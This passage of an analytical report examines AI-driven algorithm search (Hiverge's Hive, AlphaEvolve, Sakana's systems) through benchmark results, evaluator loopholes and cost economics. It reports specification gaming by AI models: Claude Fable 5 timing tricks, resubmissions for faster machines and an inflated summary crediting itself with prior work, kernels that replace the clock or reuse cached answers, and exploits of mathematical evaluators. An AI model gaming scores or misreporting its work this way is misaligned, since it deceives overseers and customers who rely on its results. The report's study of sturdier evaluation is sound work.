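Kahn reported in 2025 that Hiverge had made an already optimised training algorithm three times faster. He probably meant a task other than CIFAR-10, or a much older baseline. A program three times as fast as Jordan's would take 0.86 seconds. Kahn also lists computer vision improvements separately, and CIFAR-10 is a computer vision test. In its press release that week, Hiverge claimed only "more than 15%" on established benchmarks, which fits the CIFAR-10 result much better.

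The older baseline could be the record from 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *hlb-cifar10* describes that program as taking just under 6.3 seconds, 3.2 times Hiverge's 1.98 seconds. But Jordan had already beaten that record twice before Hiverge set its own, so a threefold gain over it would be weak evidence of the Hive's ability. If Kahn meant another task, Hiverge doesn't appear to have published the result.

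### Fulcrum's test

Fulcrum tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT 5.5 from OpenAI. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models could run commands and Python code but had no internet access. They worked in a simple loop of trying something, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Unlike FunSearch, the setup had no islands of competing programs.

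All three started with Hiverge's program. Fable's best run cut the time from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds, or 7.6%, mainly by training on smaller pictures first. The network started with 24 × 24 versions, moved to 28 × 28 and finished at the full 32 × 32. A 24 × 24 picture has only 56% as many pixels as the original, so each early step takes much less work. Smaller pictures also contain less information, so the network needed slightly more steps, but the time saved on the early steps more than made up for the extra ones.

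The idea, known as **progressive resizing**, was already common in speed contests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, but nobody seems to have used it in the public CIFAR-10 programs. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it, so the discovery was not luck.

Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum gave them Jordan's instead. Their measured gains of 22.9% and 23.4% are close to the Hive's 24% over the same program, but they aren't comparable, because Fulcrum had lengthened Jordan's training schedule to 10.5 passes to make sure it reached 94%, and most of the gain came from cutting it back to between 9 and 9.75. With the timing software used in these runs, Jordan's program took 3.7 seconds. A 23% cut brings that to about 2.8 seconds, still well behind the 2.16 seconds Hiverge's program took.

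Both models raised the idea of progressive resizing but never tried it. In one run, Opus listed it as an idea, then wrongly recalled that Jordan's fastest program already did something similar. A test would have taken a few seconds of computing.

#### How much of Fable's gain was real?

Fulcrum's software recorded a 22.0% improvement for Fable during the runs, about three times the confirmed gain. Part of the difference came from **specification gaming**, which means raising the score in a way that satisfies a task's literal wording but not its purpose. Fulcrum found three main tricks.

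Fable's program prepared the whitened layer and all the shifted and mirrored training images before timing began, whereas Hiverge's program does this work during the timed run. Jordan's rules would not allow this work to be done before timing, because it needs the training images.

Fable also resubmitted programs to try to get a faster machine, since the tests ran on rented computers whose A100s varied in speed. In one run it did this for about 60 rounds. It also made copies of a program with only trivial differences, so that the software would treat each as new and time it separately.

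The third trick was a 60-second pause before the timed part. This let the chip recover from its power limit and saved about 9 milliseconds.

Fulcrum's final measurements show what the first two tricks would have been worth to Fable's best program:

| Version | Seconds | Gain over Hiverge |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge's program | 1.978 | – |
| Fable's program after the audit | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| With preparation off the clock | 1.766 | 10.7% |
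| On selected fast machines as well | 1.726 | 12.7% |

These tricks don't explain the whole gap to 22.0%. The earlier figure came from different timing software, which ran each program only 4 to 16 times. Another run also switched to two chips in a single-chip contest and recorded a time of 1.14 seconds. If the 22.0% is an average over Fable's runs, that run would have raised it considerably.

The gaming often began after the useful work had ended. Fable marked its best run complete after using half of its tokens. An automatic message then told it to keep improving, and its next idea was the 60-second pause. The Hive can also search for as long as a customer pays, so it may be prone to the same gaming once real improvements run out.

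Fable usually used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or the code that runs on the chip, which suggests that it could distinguish these from other changes. Its own reports were still unreliable. A customer who read only the summary of one run would have credited Fable with years of other people's work. The summary listed the whitened layer, the compact network and the optimiser as Fable's achievements, although all three were in the program it had received. It also gave the starting time as 12 seconds, when the first recorded time was about 2.17 seconds.

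#### Is this a fair comparison with the Hive?

In earlier trials, Fulcrum found that Fable could reproduce Hiverge's entire program from memory, and that Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had memorised Jordan's. Starting from an ordinary program would have tested memory as much as research ability, so Fulcrum gave the models the record-holding program and asked them to improve on it.

That makes the 7.6% more convincing, but Fable started where the Hive had stopped, so its success doesn't show that it could have found the Hive's improvements unaided. No one has tested the Hive with the same program, the same budget and an equally recent model, and Hiverge hasn't said how much computing its own search used. The test does show that a general-purpose model in a simple loop could improve on the Hive's published work, even though Fawzi said in 2025 that coding agents are not good at this kind of problem.

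A fair comparison would also need equal costs. The closest study is still the equal-budget comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, in which simple methods often matched ShinkaEvolve's evolutionary search. That fits Fulcrum's result, in which Fable also needed no elaborate search. But the study used mathematical problems and tested ShinkaEvolve rather than the Hive, so a company with a large logistics program can't draw a firm conclusion from it.

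No one appears to have published an attempt to beat the CIFAR-10 record with a newer model. Evidence about other models comes from programming contests and a related race to train language models.

### Winning a contest against people

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent came 21st in an AtCoder contest in May 2025 and won another that December against 804 human participants. The December run cost $1,300 and called two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, almost 4,800 times in four hours.

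The problem was to plan production over 500 steps. Some machines made apples, others made apple-making machines, and others made the machines that made those. Adding machines that build machines early on increases later output, but doing so for too long leaves too little time to make apples.

ALE-Agent's program made a plan with a greedy rule and improved it by **simulated annealing**, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to escape a dead end. Most such programs change one or two steps at a time, but this one could also rebuild large parts of the plan, which let it switch to a different overall strategy. AtCoder's experts had expected programs to compare several overall plans first and then refine the best. The greedy rule counted machines' future output before they were running, so it did not undervalue early investments.

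Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. He was impressed by the result but thought that people were still better at designing the greedy part and that the agent had won by making a huge number of attempts.

The agent is also less consistent than one victory suggests. Across all its contests, it ranked 66th among active participants. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, said it did especially well in short ones, where a program that can write and test code quickly has the biggest advantage over people. A business that can give its engineers three months to solve a problem may benefit less from such an agent.

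ALE-Agent's developers gave it knowledge about this type of problem in addition to a Hive-like search. A company that rents the models ALE-Agent used may have to supply both the search and the expertise.

### Training a language model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun resembles the CIFAR-10 contest, but the program trains a small language model, and the clock stops when the model predicts unseen text well enough. Results have changed quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents, given each of 19 earlier record programs, could reproduce the next improvement, in some cases with hints. Even the best agents recovered less than half of the speed that people had gained, according to a summary of the paper.

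By the following spring, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. Over two weeks, two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs and used around 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 cut the number of steps to 2,930 and GPT 5.5 to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

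The agents relied on people for much of this. They could read proposals that human contestants had posted online, and they combined and tuned these well. In one phase, when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting program. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue alone.

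Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment without the human ideas. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, all without internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. The table shows the best result for some of the models.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
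| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's software | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K3, with the Kimi Code software | 2,974 | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in the earlier experiment, when it could read other people's proposals, but only 3,234 in the later one without them. It also had far more time and help in the earlier experiment, so the proposals don't explain the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests that an agent's record may not be a reliable measure of what it can discover alone.

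The two results for Kimi K3 separate the effect of the model from the effect of the software around it. Changing the software closed another 6 percentage points of the gap, while the best and weakest models differed by more than 70 points. These runs vary a lot by chance, so the 6 points may be partly luck, and Hiverge's own system, the Hive, may be better than either program. But if the pattern holds for industrial problems, a customer would gain more from a new model than from better search software, and all of Hiverge's rivals can rent the same models.

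The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models dropped ideas after one bad run, or after failures caused by bugs in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and removed parts that had stopped helping. When single changes no longer worked, Fable tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together. Evolutionary systems keep weaker programs for much the same reason, so the best models may now be able to do part of the Hive software's job without it.

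None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable's progressive resizing was not fundamentally new either, and the Hive's chemistry algorithms mostly were not. On this evidence, the Hive has no clear advantage in originality.

The company Recursive has an automated research system that is more similar to the Hive. On the timed version of the NanoGPT contest, people had cut training from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds on eight H100 chips. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, a second-hand account, reports that Recursive's system reached 77.5 seconds, a gain of under 3% on a program that many people had already optimised.

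Recursive's gain was larger on a problem that people had worked on less. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes a contest to train the best small language model with a fixed amount of computing. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Recursive lowered the best score from 0.9372 to 0.9109, or reached the old score 1.3 times as fast. According to BestHub, a second attempt from a plain starting program reached 0.9344, which also beat the previous best. The size of the gain seems to depend heavily on how much work people have already done, and they have usually done less on a customer's private code than on a public benchmark.

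### Could AI speed up AI research?

In each of these contests, an AI system tries to make AI training cheaper. If cheaper training leads to better models, and those models find further savings, each improvement could help produce the next. Google has already used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to shorten Gemini's training.

The total gain from such a loop depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a model makes training 8% faster and the laboratory uses the saved time to run more experiments. If those experiments yield another 4%, the next round 2%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one, the total levels off at about 17%. If every round yields at least as much as the one before, progress keeps accelerating.

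We can't tell from the CIFAR-10 record which is more likely. The Hive cut the time by 24% and Fable cut it by another 7.6%, but the two searches may have used very different amounts of computing. Gains on a single fixed task also have to shrink eventually, while AI research as a whole can move on to new problems.

Small contests can still produce methods that are useful elsewhere. Muon helped set the CIFAR-10 record and is also used to train language models. But humans invented Muon, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would work in large-scale training.

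Fulcrum takes the possibility seriously mainly because Fable did the whole job on a small scale. It proposed an idea, ran the experiments and improved a record that people and the Hive had already worked on. Fulcrum chose the task partly because it is precisely defined and people have done some work on it, but not so much that little is left to find.

Its first argument against expecting models to run a large project alone is that researchers have to build an environment in which a model can do useful work, and this takes more human effort as the task gets more complex. Recursive picked tasks with clear measures, little random variation and evaluators that it could protect against cheating, which supports this point. Training a leading model, by contrast, involves many decisions whose effects may not show for weeks, and no single score captures them.

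The other obstacle is the behaviour that inflated Fable's score. Models told to improve a number tend to do it the easiest way they can, and a long project has many more loopholes than a two-second program. Fulcrum suspects this tendency comes from training that rewards models for passing automatic checks, and doesn't know how hard it would be to remove. Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of automated reports on its later experiment, which included Fable 5. But its agents had fewer ways to cheat, because the score counted training steps, which a faster machine could not reduce.

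## What happens when the score misses what the customer wants?

A search like the Hive's keeps whatever scores well. If a mistake in the evaluator lets a bad program score well, the search will probably find that program, because it makes many attempts and judges them only by score. An engineer who saw a delivery route become a third shorter overnight would suspect a measurement error, but the search would build its next programs from the one that produced that result.

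### Three ways to get the score wrong

The delivery van serves customers 2 km and 8 km east of its depot and 3 km west of it, and its shortest round trip is 22 km.

**A faulty test** measures the wrong number. Suppose the evaluator's author forgets to count the drive home. A route that visits the western customer first and finishes at the far eastern one then scores 14 km. That looks like a saving of 36%, but the van still has to drive 8 km back, so the real distance is 22 km, the same as before.

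A score can leave out something the customer cares about. Suppose the evaluator now counts the whole trip, but the western customer is a café that needs its bread early. The van can drive the 22 km loop in either direction, reaching the café after 3 km one way or 19 km the other. A score based only on total distance rates both directions equally.

**Outdated data** makes a program fit conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the hundred past days in the evaluator all come from a winter when a factory on the eastern road was closed. The search might choose a timetable that relies on light traffic there. When the factory reopens, the van runs late, even though the program and the evaluator have not changed.

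A programmer can correct a faulty test as soon as somebody notices it. It takes someone who knows the business to see that the score leaves out something the customer wants. Outdated data may cause no trouble until the program is in use.

### Sakana's chip kernels

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted Sakana's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks.

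Users of the social network X soon tried the system. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Sakana apologised and promised to revise its paper. In a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and used it to avoid some of the correctness checks.

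This was probably a loophole in KernelBench, a public set of tests for AI-written kernels. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran a correct reference program before the new kernel, so the reference program's answer could still be in the chip's memory when the new kernel started. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing, which made them very fast, and still passed because the evaluator read the output from that same memory.

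In September 2025, Sakana published a revised paper by Lange, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It reports that a new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the team removed the flawed tasks, more than 80 of the 200, the average fell to 1.49.

Two of the removed tasks had different kinds of flaws. One multiplied a matrix by another that had zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row, but the reference program carried out the full multiplication. The new kernel scaled the rows and ran 51 times as fast. Its answers were right, but the fault was in the baseline, which a competent programmer could have improved in the same way.

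The other task used softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was always 1. The AI-written kernel put in the 1 directly and ran 124 times as fast, but this shortcut doesn't work for longer lists.

Lange and colleagues also found a mild form of the outdated-data problem. They tuned kernels for one input size and then tried them on others. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on the new sizes, while one for a larger part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. A customer that changes the size of its model could lose a gain that was real when the engineers measured it.

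Stricter tests have not stopped the gaming. The benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), published in March 2026, rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. These were the most common tricks:

| Trick | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task called for | 259 |
| Replacing the function that reads the clock | 134 |
| Moving work to a queue that the clock did not cover | 100 |
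| Saving the answer during the correctness check and reusing it during timing | 67 |

The score was based on speed and didn't measure precision beyond what was needed to pass, so lower-precision answers lost no credit, even though a customer might need the extra digits. The other three tricks exploited faults in the test itself.

### Loopholes in mathematics

Expert mathematicians have the same trouble with evaluators. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, published in November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The four also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem. Tao wrote in a blog post,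 copied in Neon Vagabond's *math discovery at scale*, that it was "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

One of his examples is Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon (one with no dents) has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a polygon without such a corner. Computers usually store distances with rounding errors, so the first evaluator accepted distances that were almost equal. But if four corners lie within a millionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any fifth corner also differ by at most a millionth. A program could therefore pass by crowding corners together, without answering Erdős's question.

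The researchers fixed this by scaling every polygon to the same width and dividing the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If that side becomes 1,000 times shorter, the same error counts a million times as much. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four, so the question stayed open.

Another loophole appeared when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. For example, the function 0.5 − sin²(10πx) equals 0.5 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so a check at those points would find it positive, but it is −0.5 halfway between them. A test of a satellite plan would have the same weakness if it checked the battery only once a minute.

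These problems take only a sentence or two to state, and some of the world's best mathematicians wrote the evaluators. A company's logistics problem has many more conditions, and its staff may never have written some of them down.

### Held-out cases and careful timing

Held-out cases show whether a program has fitted its training cases too closely, and Finger and colleagues used held-out bond lengths for this purpose. But they don't reveal a faulty evaluator if that same evaluator scores them. For example, an evaluator that leaves out the van's drive home will make the held-out days look too short, just as it does the training days.

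It helps to score the held-out cases in a different, more realistic way. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a study that let agents improve their code on one set of tasks and scored the results on another set they couldn't see. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the agent has probably been gaming the test. For the delivery firm, the second score could come from odometer readings on a few real rounds.

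Customers should also use held-out cases sparingly. Suppose a worthless rule has an even chance of beating the baseline on any one day. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning on all ten held-out days, so a perfect result is strong evidence if the customer tests only one rule. If the customer tests 1,000 worthless rules and picks the best, there is a 62% chance that at least one has a perfect result by luck.

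If the firm picks its held-out days at random from the winter when the factory was closed, they will have the same light traffic as the other days from that winter. The most recent days are a better test, though they can't show what will happen after the next change.

When speed is part of the score, the evaluator should time each program many times on the same machine. This averages out chance variation and would have stopped Fable from resubmitting its CIFAR-10 programs in the hope of getting a faster chip. Repeated timing doesn't stop a program from tampering with the clock, so the clock has to run outside the program's control and stop only when all the work is finished. Each timed run also needs new inputs so that the program can't reuse a saved answer.

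Another easy check is whether a result is possible. The van's round trip can't be shorter than 22 km, so a score of 14 km would expose the bug. *SOL-ExecBench* applies the same idea by comparing kernel performance with the limits of the hardware.

### Reading the code

Hiverge has a good argument here. Finger and colleagues point out that experts, or even language models, can inspect the Hive's programs. A line that replaces the clock or hard-codes an answer is easy to spot in a short kernel, while a network with a million weights has no such line to find. The customer also chooses the measure and can change it after seeing what the search produces.

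The argument is weaker for a program as long as the Hive's 1,600-line Beluga planner. An engineer who has tested each part separately may still not see how the parts will behave together on an untried case. Some lines are also easy to read but hard to judge. For example, only more tests can show whether the water algorithm's special rules for certain bond lengths reflect chemistry or an accident of the training cases.

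In most of their experiments with AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and his co-authors evolved programs that searched for a mathematical object. They found these programs hard to interpret but could still study the objects the programs found. A customer can likewise check the finished plans without examining how the planner works, but this gives up part of the advantage over a neural network.

Reading the code is least useful when the score omits something the customer wants, because the program won't show what is missing. Engineers reading a routing program wouldn't learn from it that a café needs its bread early. A dispatcher who saw the van arrive there at noon would notice the problem at once, so customers should have experienced staff review the plans as well as having engineers review the code.

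A generated program can also exploit the scoring in more ways than a neural network can, because it can run any command the sandbox allows. A network that only picks which machine should run a job can't replace the clock. Generated code therefore needs more inspection than a network, though it is also easier to inspect.

Language models can do some of the reading, but they also make mistakes. Lange and colleagues used 2025 models to look for three kinds of error in kernels, and the models were right 73% to 82% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of bad kernels would let through 200 out of every 1,000. Current models are probably better, but the search continues until something passes, so the kernels that survive will tend to have the errors that the checker misses.

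Letting customers set the measure also gives them the hardest job. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks that remain for mathematicians. Hiverge's customers know their business better than Hiverge does, but they may never have had to write down everything that makes a plan good.

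### Proving that a program is correct

Tests show that a program worked on the cases somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible case. For example, a program that adds items to a bin with a capacity of 10 must leave the load at 10 or less. Its last step replaces the load with load + item, so load + item must be at most 10 before that step. A program that always checks this first never overfills the bin, whatever items arrive.

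Reasoning about what must hold before and after each step is called Hoare logic. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of the argument automatically, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

AI systems could do little of this in 2025. On one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve found a pattern in three dimensions, a second Google system proved that it always works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard to translate, so the researchers had to check them by hand.

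A year later, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used proof to check entire quantum programs. This DeepMind study of 17 November 2026 worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a specification in Lean. It defined the problem, what a correct program must do and how to count its cost, with blanks for the program and the proofs.
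2. Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in the blanks. They shared proved results and dead ends on a wiki and met every four hours to criticise each other's ideas.
3. A separate verifier compared each submission with a frozen copy of the specification. It rejected any that had changed the problem, added assumptions or given a cost that didn't match the proof.

For the programs in the table, the cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially demanding operations for an error-corrected quantum computer. A program with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates has a cost of about 370,000.

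| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven reaction in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

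The agents also improved methods for searching a list with several queries at once. The improved methods found all the wanted items in up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

The arcsine result is the largest, but most of the improvement didn't depend on proof. The agents first used a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and this alone reduced the resources needed to about 1/260 of a 2018 baseline. Proof then let them use other gates, which reduced the remaining requirement by 11%.

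Proof mattered more for the three scientific programs because they are far too large to simulate. Their baselines are also stricter. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues first improved the published method with newer techniques, roughly halving the computing resources it needed. The reduction would have been about fivefold if measured against the published figure.

None of the scientific programs can run yet. The researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform about a million operations, while each run of the fusion program needs about 100 billion T gates.

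A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Some agents lowered their score by exploiting the way the specification counted Toffoli gates, a kind of three-qubit operation, without making the circuit any better, so the researchers had to revise it. A specification can also be too strict. The one for the light-driven reaction required correct results even for states that can't occur in nature, which may have ruled out more efficient programs.

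The cost formula can also miss what the customer wants. It treats halving the qubits as equal to halving the T gates, but qubits will probably be scarcer on early machines. So even with a proof, people still have to check the specification, though that is much easier than checking every program the agents write.

### Satellites and trading rules

An operator can specify part of what makes a satellite schedule good, such as limits on turning speed and viewing times. An ordinary program can check each finished plan against these limits before the operator sends it. Checking each plan is easier than proving that the planner is correct in every case, and it blocks impossible plans just as well.

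The value of the pictures is harder to specify. An operator can't prove that the points it gives each image match what its customers want, or that the sky will be clear. Testing on recent held-out days would help, especially if the operator scores the plans using the weather that followed. The best test is probably to run the old and new planners side by side for a few weeks and have experienced staff compare their plans. Timing repeated runs matters only if the operator needs new plans quickly.

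Hiverge has customers in finance, and proof is even less useful for a trading rule. A firm could prove that a program never holds more than £1 million of one share, but not that it will make money tomorrow. The evaluator also has to include trading costs, because a rule that gains 0.10% per trade before costs loses money if each trade costs 0.15%.

Past prices are weak evidence that a trading rule will work, because other traders change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the same opportunity. A firm could hold out the most recent year of prices and test the rule on it only once, then trade small sums before risking more. Reading the code helps most if the rule is short and somebody can explain why it should work. The firm should also decide in advance how large a loss will make it stop, so that it can stop even if nobody yet knows whether the cause is a bug, a missing cost or a change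 in the market.

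## When does a tailored algorithm pay, and who else sells the search for one?

Alhussein Fawzi told Dina that tailored algorithms are worth more than better general-purpose ones. If he was right, Hiverge could build a large business by running a separate search for each customer.

The claim compares the total savings from general-purpose methods with the total from tailored algorithms. Suppose 10,000 companies each spend $1 million a year on some task, and a better general-purpose method saves each of them 1%. That method saves $100 million a year and only has to be found once. A tailored algorithm that saves one of these companies 20% is worth $200,000 a year, so matching the general method would take 500 such algorithms, each with its own search, checks and upkeep. Nobody appears to have published figures showing which total is larger in practice. A single company has an easier calculation,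 because it only needs to know whether its own saving would exceed its own costs.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Fawzi's claim has some support from theory. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. They defined a search method as any rule that tests one option at a time and uses the scores so far to pick the next.

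Suppose a van driver has a choice of three roads, each either clear or blocked. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible mornings. The driver has time to try two roads and succeeds if either is clear. The table shows how often two rules succeed.

| | Try road 1, then 2 | Try road 2, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four mornings with road 1 clear | 4 | 3 |
| Four mornings with road 1 blocked | 2 | 3 |
| All eight mornings | 6 | 6 |

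No other rule does better than six of the eight mornings, because the first road is clear on four of them and whichever road the driver tries next is clear on two of the other four.

In general, let f stand for a problem, m for the number of tests and d for the list of scores they produce. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where P is the probability that a method gets those scores, and the sum covers every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on the rest.

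If roadworks close road 1 for a month, only the second row of the table matters, and the driver should start with road 2. Fawzi likewise argues that a company that knows its own cases can use a method that would be worse for somebody else.

But the theorem doesn't show that tailoring is worth the money. Nearly all the possible problems it averages over look like random noise, where the score of one option doesn't help predict the score of a similar one. Real delivery routes are much more regular, since swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the distance only a little. A general routing method can exploit this for every delivery firm. Wolpert and Macready themselves thought that years of research had fitted algorithms to the routing problems researchers cared about. That supports using a method designed for routing, but not necessarily paying for one tailored to a single firm.

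They also stressed that a pattern in a problem helps only if somebody knows it and builds it into the method. In the Hive, that knowledge has to come from the customer's description and test cases, or from the language model's training.

The theorem also doesn't apply to much of what Hiverge sells. It compares methods by how many options they test, not by how long the computer takes, so it doesn't cover making an existing program run faster. It doesn't cover branch and bound either. Many exact solvers use this technique to rule out whole groups of plans by looking at incomplete ones. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a tailored heuristic will beat a solver, although one may.

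The theorem is also a problem for companies that sell search software. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would not have been published if researchers had to explain how their methods got around it. The best defense of the Hive is that its language model uses information about the problem to guide the search, so the search isn't blind. That helps only on problems where the model's knowledge is relevant, so success with one customer is limited evidence that it will succeed with the next.

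### How much does a faster algorithm save?

Suppose a company makes a fraction f of its computing s times faster, and its costs are proportional to running time. If its bill was 1, the untouched part still costs 1 − f and the faster part now costs f/s. The saving is

1 − (1 − f) − f/s = f(1 − 1/s).

With a bill of $10 million a year, f = 0.3 and s = 1.5, the company saves 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 10%, or $1 million a year. It has to pay for the search, the checking and the upkeep out of that. The table shows the yearly saving on the same bill for other values of f and s.

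| Share of the bill (f) | 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.17 million | $0.25 million | $0.45 million |
| 30% | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
| 80% | $2.7 million | $4.0 million | $7.2 million |

A tenfold speedup on 5% of a company's computing bill saves less than a 1.5-fold speedup on 30% of it. A company should therefore find out where its money goes before it asks how much faster an algorithm could be. The saving is also real only if the company can stop renting the machines it frees up or has other work for them.

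Google's best-known result shows how small f can be. Novikov and colleagues reported that speeding up one kernel by 23% cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, then f = 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23), or about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only that much.

A 1% saving can be worth having for a company as large as Google. It is worth $10 million a year to a company with a $1 billion annual computing bill, but only $100,000 to one with a $10 million bill. The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity would save the smaller company $70,000 a year, which might not pay for one engineer.

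The formula covers speed, but many customers want better plans. For them, the saving is the cost of whatever the plan controls multiplied by the percentage improvement. FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, used AlphaEvolve to shorten its routes by 10.4%, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The result is more impressive because the company had already optimised those routes. The financial gain may be modest, though. Staff travel about 15,000 km less a year, which saves 3,000 hours at 5 km an hour, or $90,000 if an hour costs $30. The algorithm would be worth more if FM Logistic could use it in many other warehouses or if faster deliveries won it new business.

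### Who gains most?

The best customer has a large computing bill, spends much of it on one calculation that it repeats constantly, and can score the result automatically. Klarna, a payments company, fits this description. It doubled the speed of one of its largest pipelines for training AI models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. If the pipeline had cost $2 million a year to run, the same work would now cost $1 million.

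The cost of such a search depends mostly on how much computing each test needs. If a chip costs $3 an hour and each of 6,000 tests takes one hour, testing costs $18,000. If each test takes 100 hours of computing, as AlphaEvolve's can, testing costs $1.8 million. The customer also pays for the language model and for its own experts' time, which can run to many months.

Some of that work is specific to the business. Coolblue, an online shop, wanted to predict demand over the next 28 days, but needed accurate figures for the first seven to keep products in stock. Its score combined the two periods and penalised forecasts that were too low. AlphaEvolve reduced the forecast error by more than 5% in about 200 attempts. At Schrödinger, which makes drug-discovery software, every candidate had to pass a full set of tests, including some on disordered water, according to Google Cloud. The result was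 about four times as fast. A company that already has such tests can start a search much more cheaply than one that has to write them.

Companies gain less when they can't agree on what a good result is. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) quotes a programmer who wondered how well the method would work on ordinary business software, where success is often unclear. Every successful case in Google's announcement had a number to improve.

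Several of Google's customers also make products that other companies use. JetBrains, for example, sells programming tools and reported that the part it had worked on ran 15% to 20% faster. It can spread the cost of one search over all its users. This partly counts against Fawzi's claim, because some of the most valuable searches may be for a better algorithm inside a general-purpose product.

### How long does a tailored algorithm last?

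Suppose the company that saves $1 million a year spends $600,000 on the search and checking, and $200,000 a year on upkeep. It recovers the initial cost after nine months. If the algorithm lasts three years, the company gains a net $1.8 million. If it has to repeat the search and checking every six months, it loses $400,000 a year.

Google's scheduling rule shows that a tailored rule can last. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that it had been in use for more than a year and was still saving computing capacity. The rule depends on how jobs use up processors and memory, a pattern that changes slowly.

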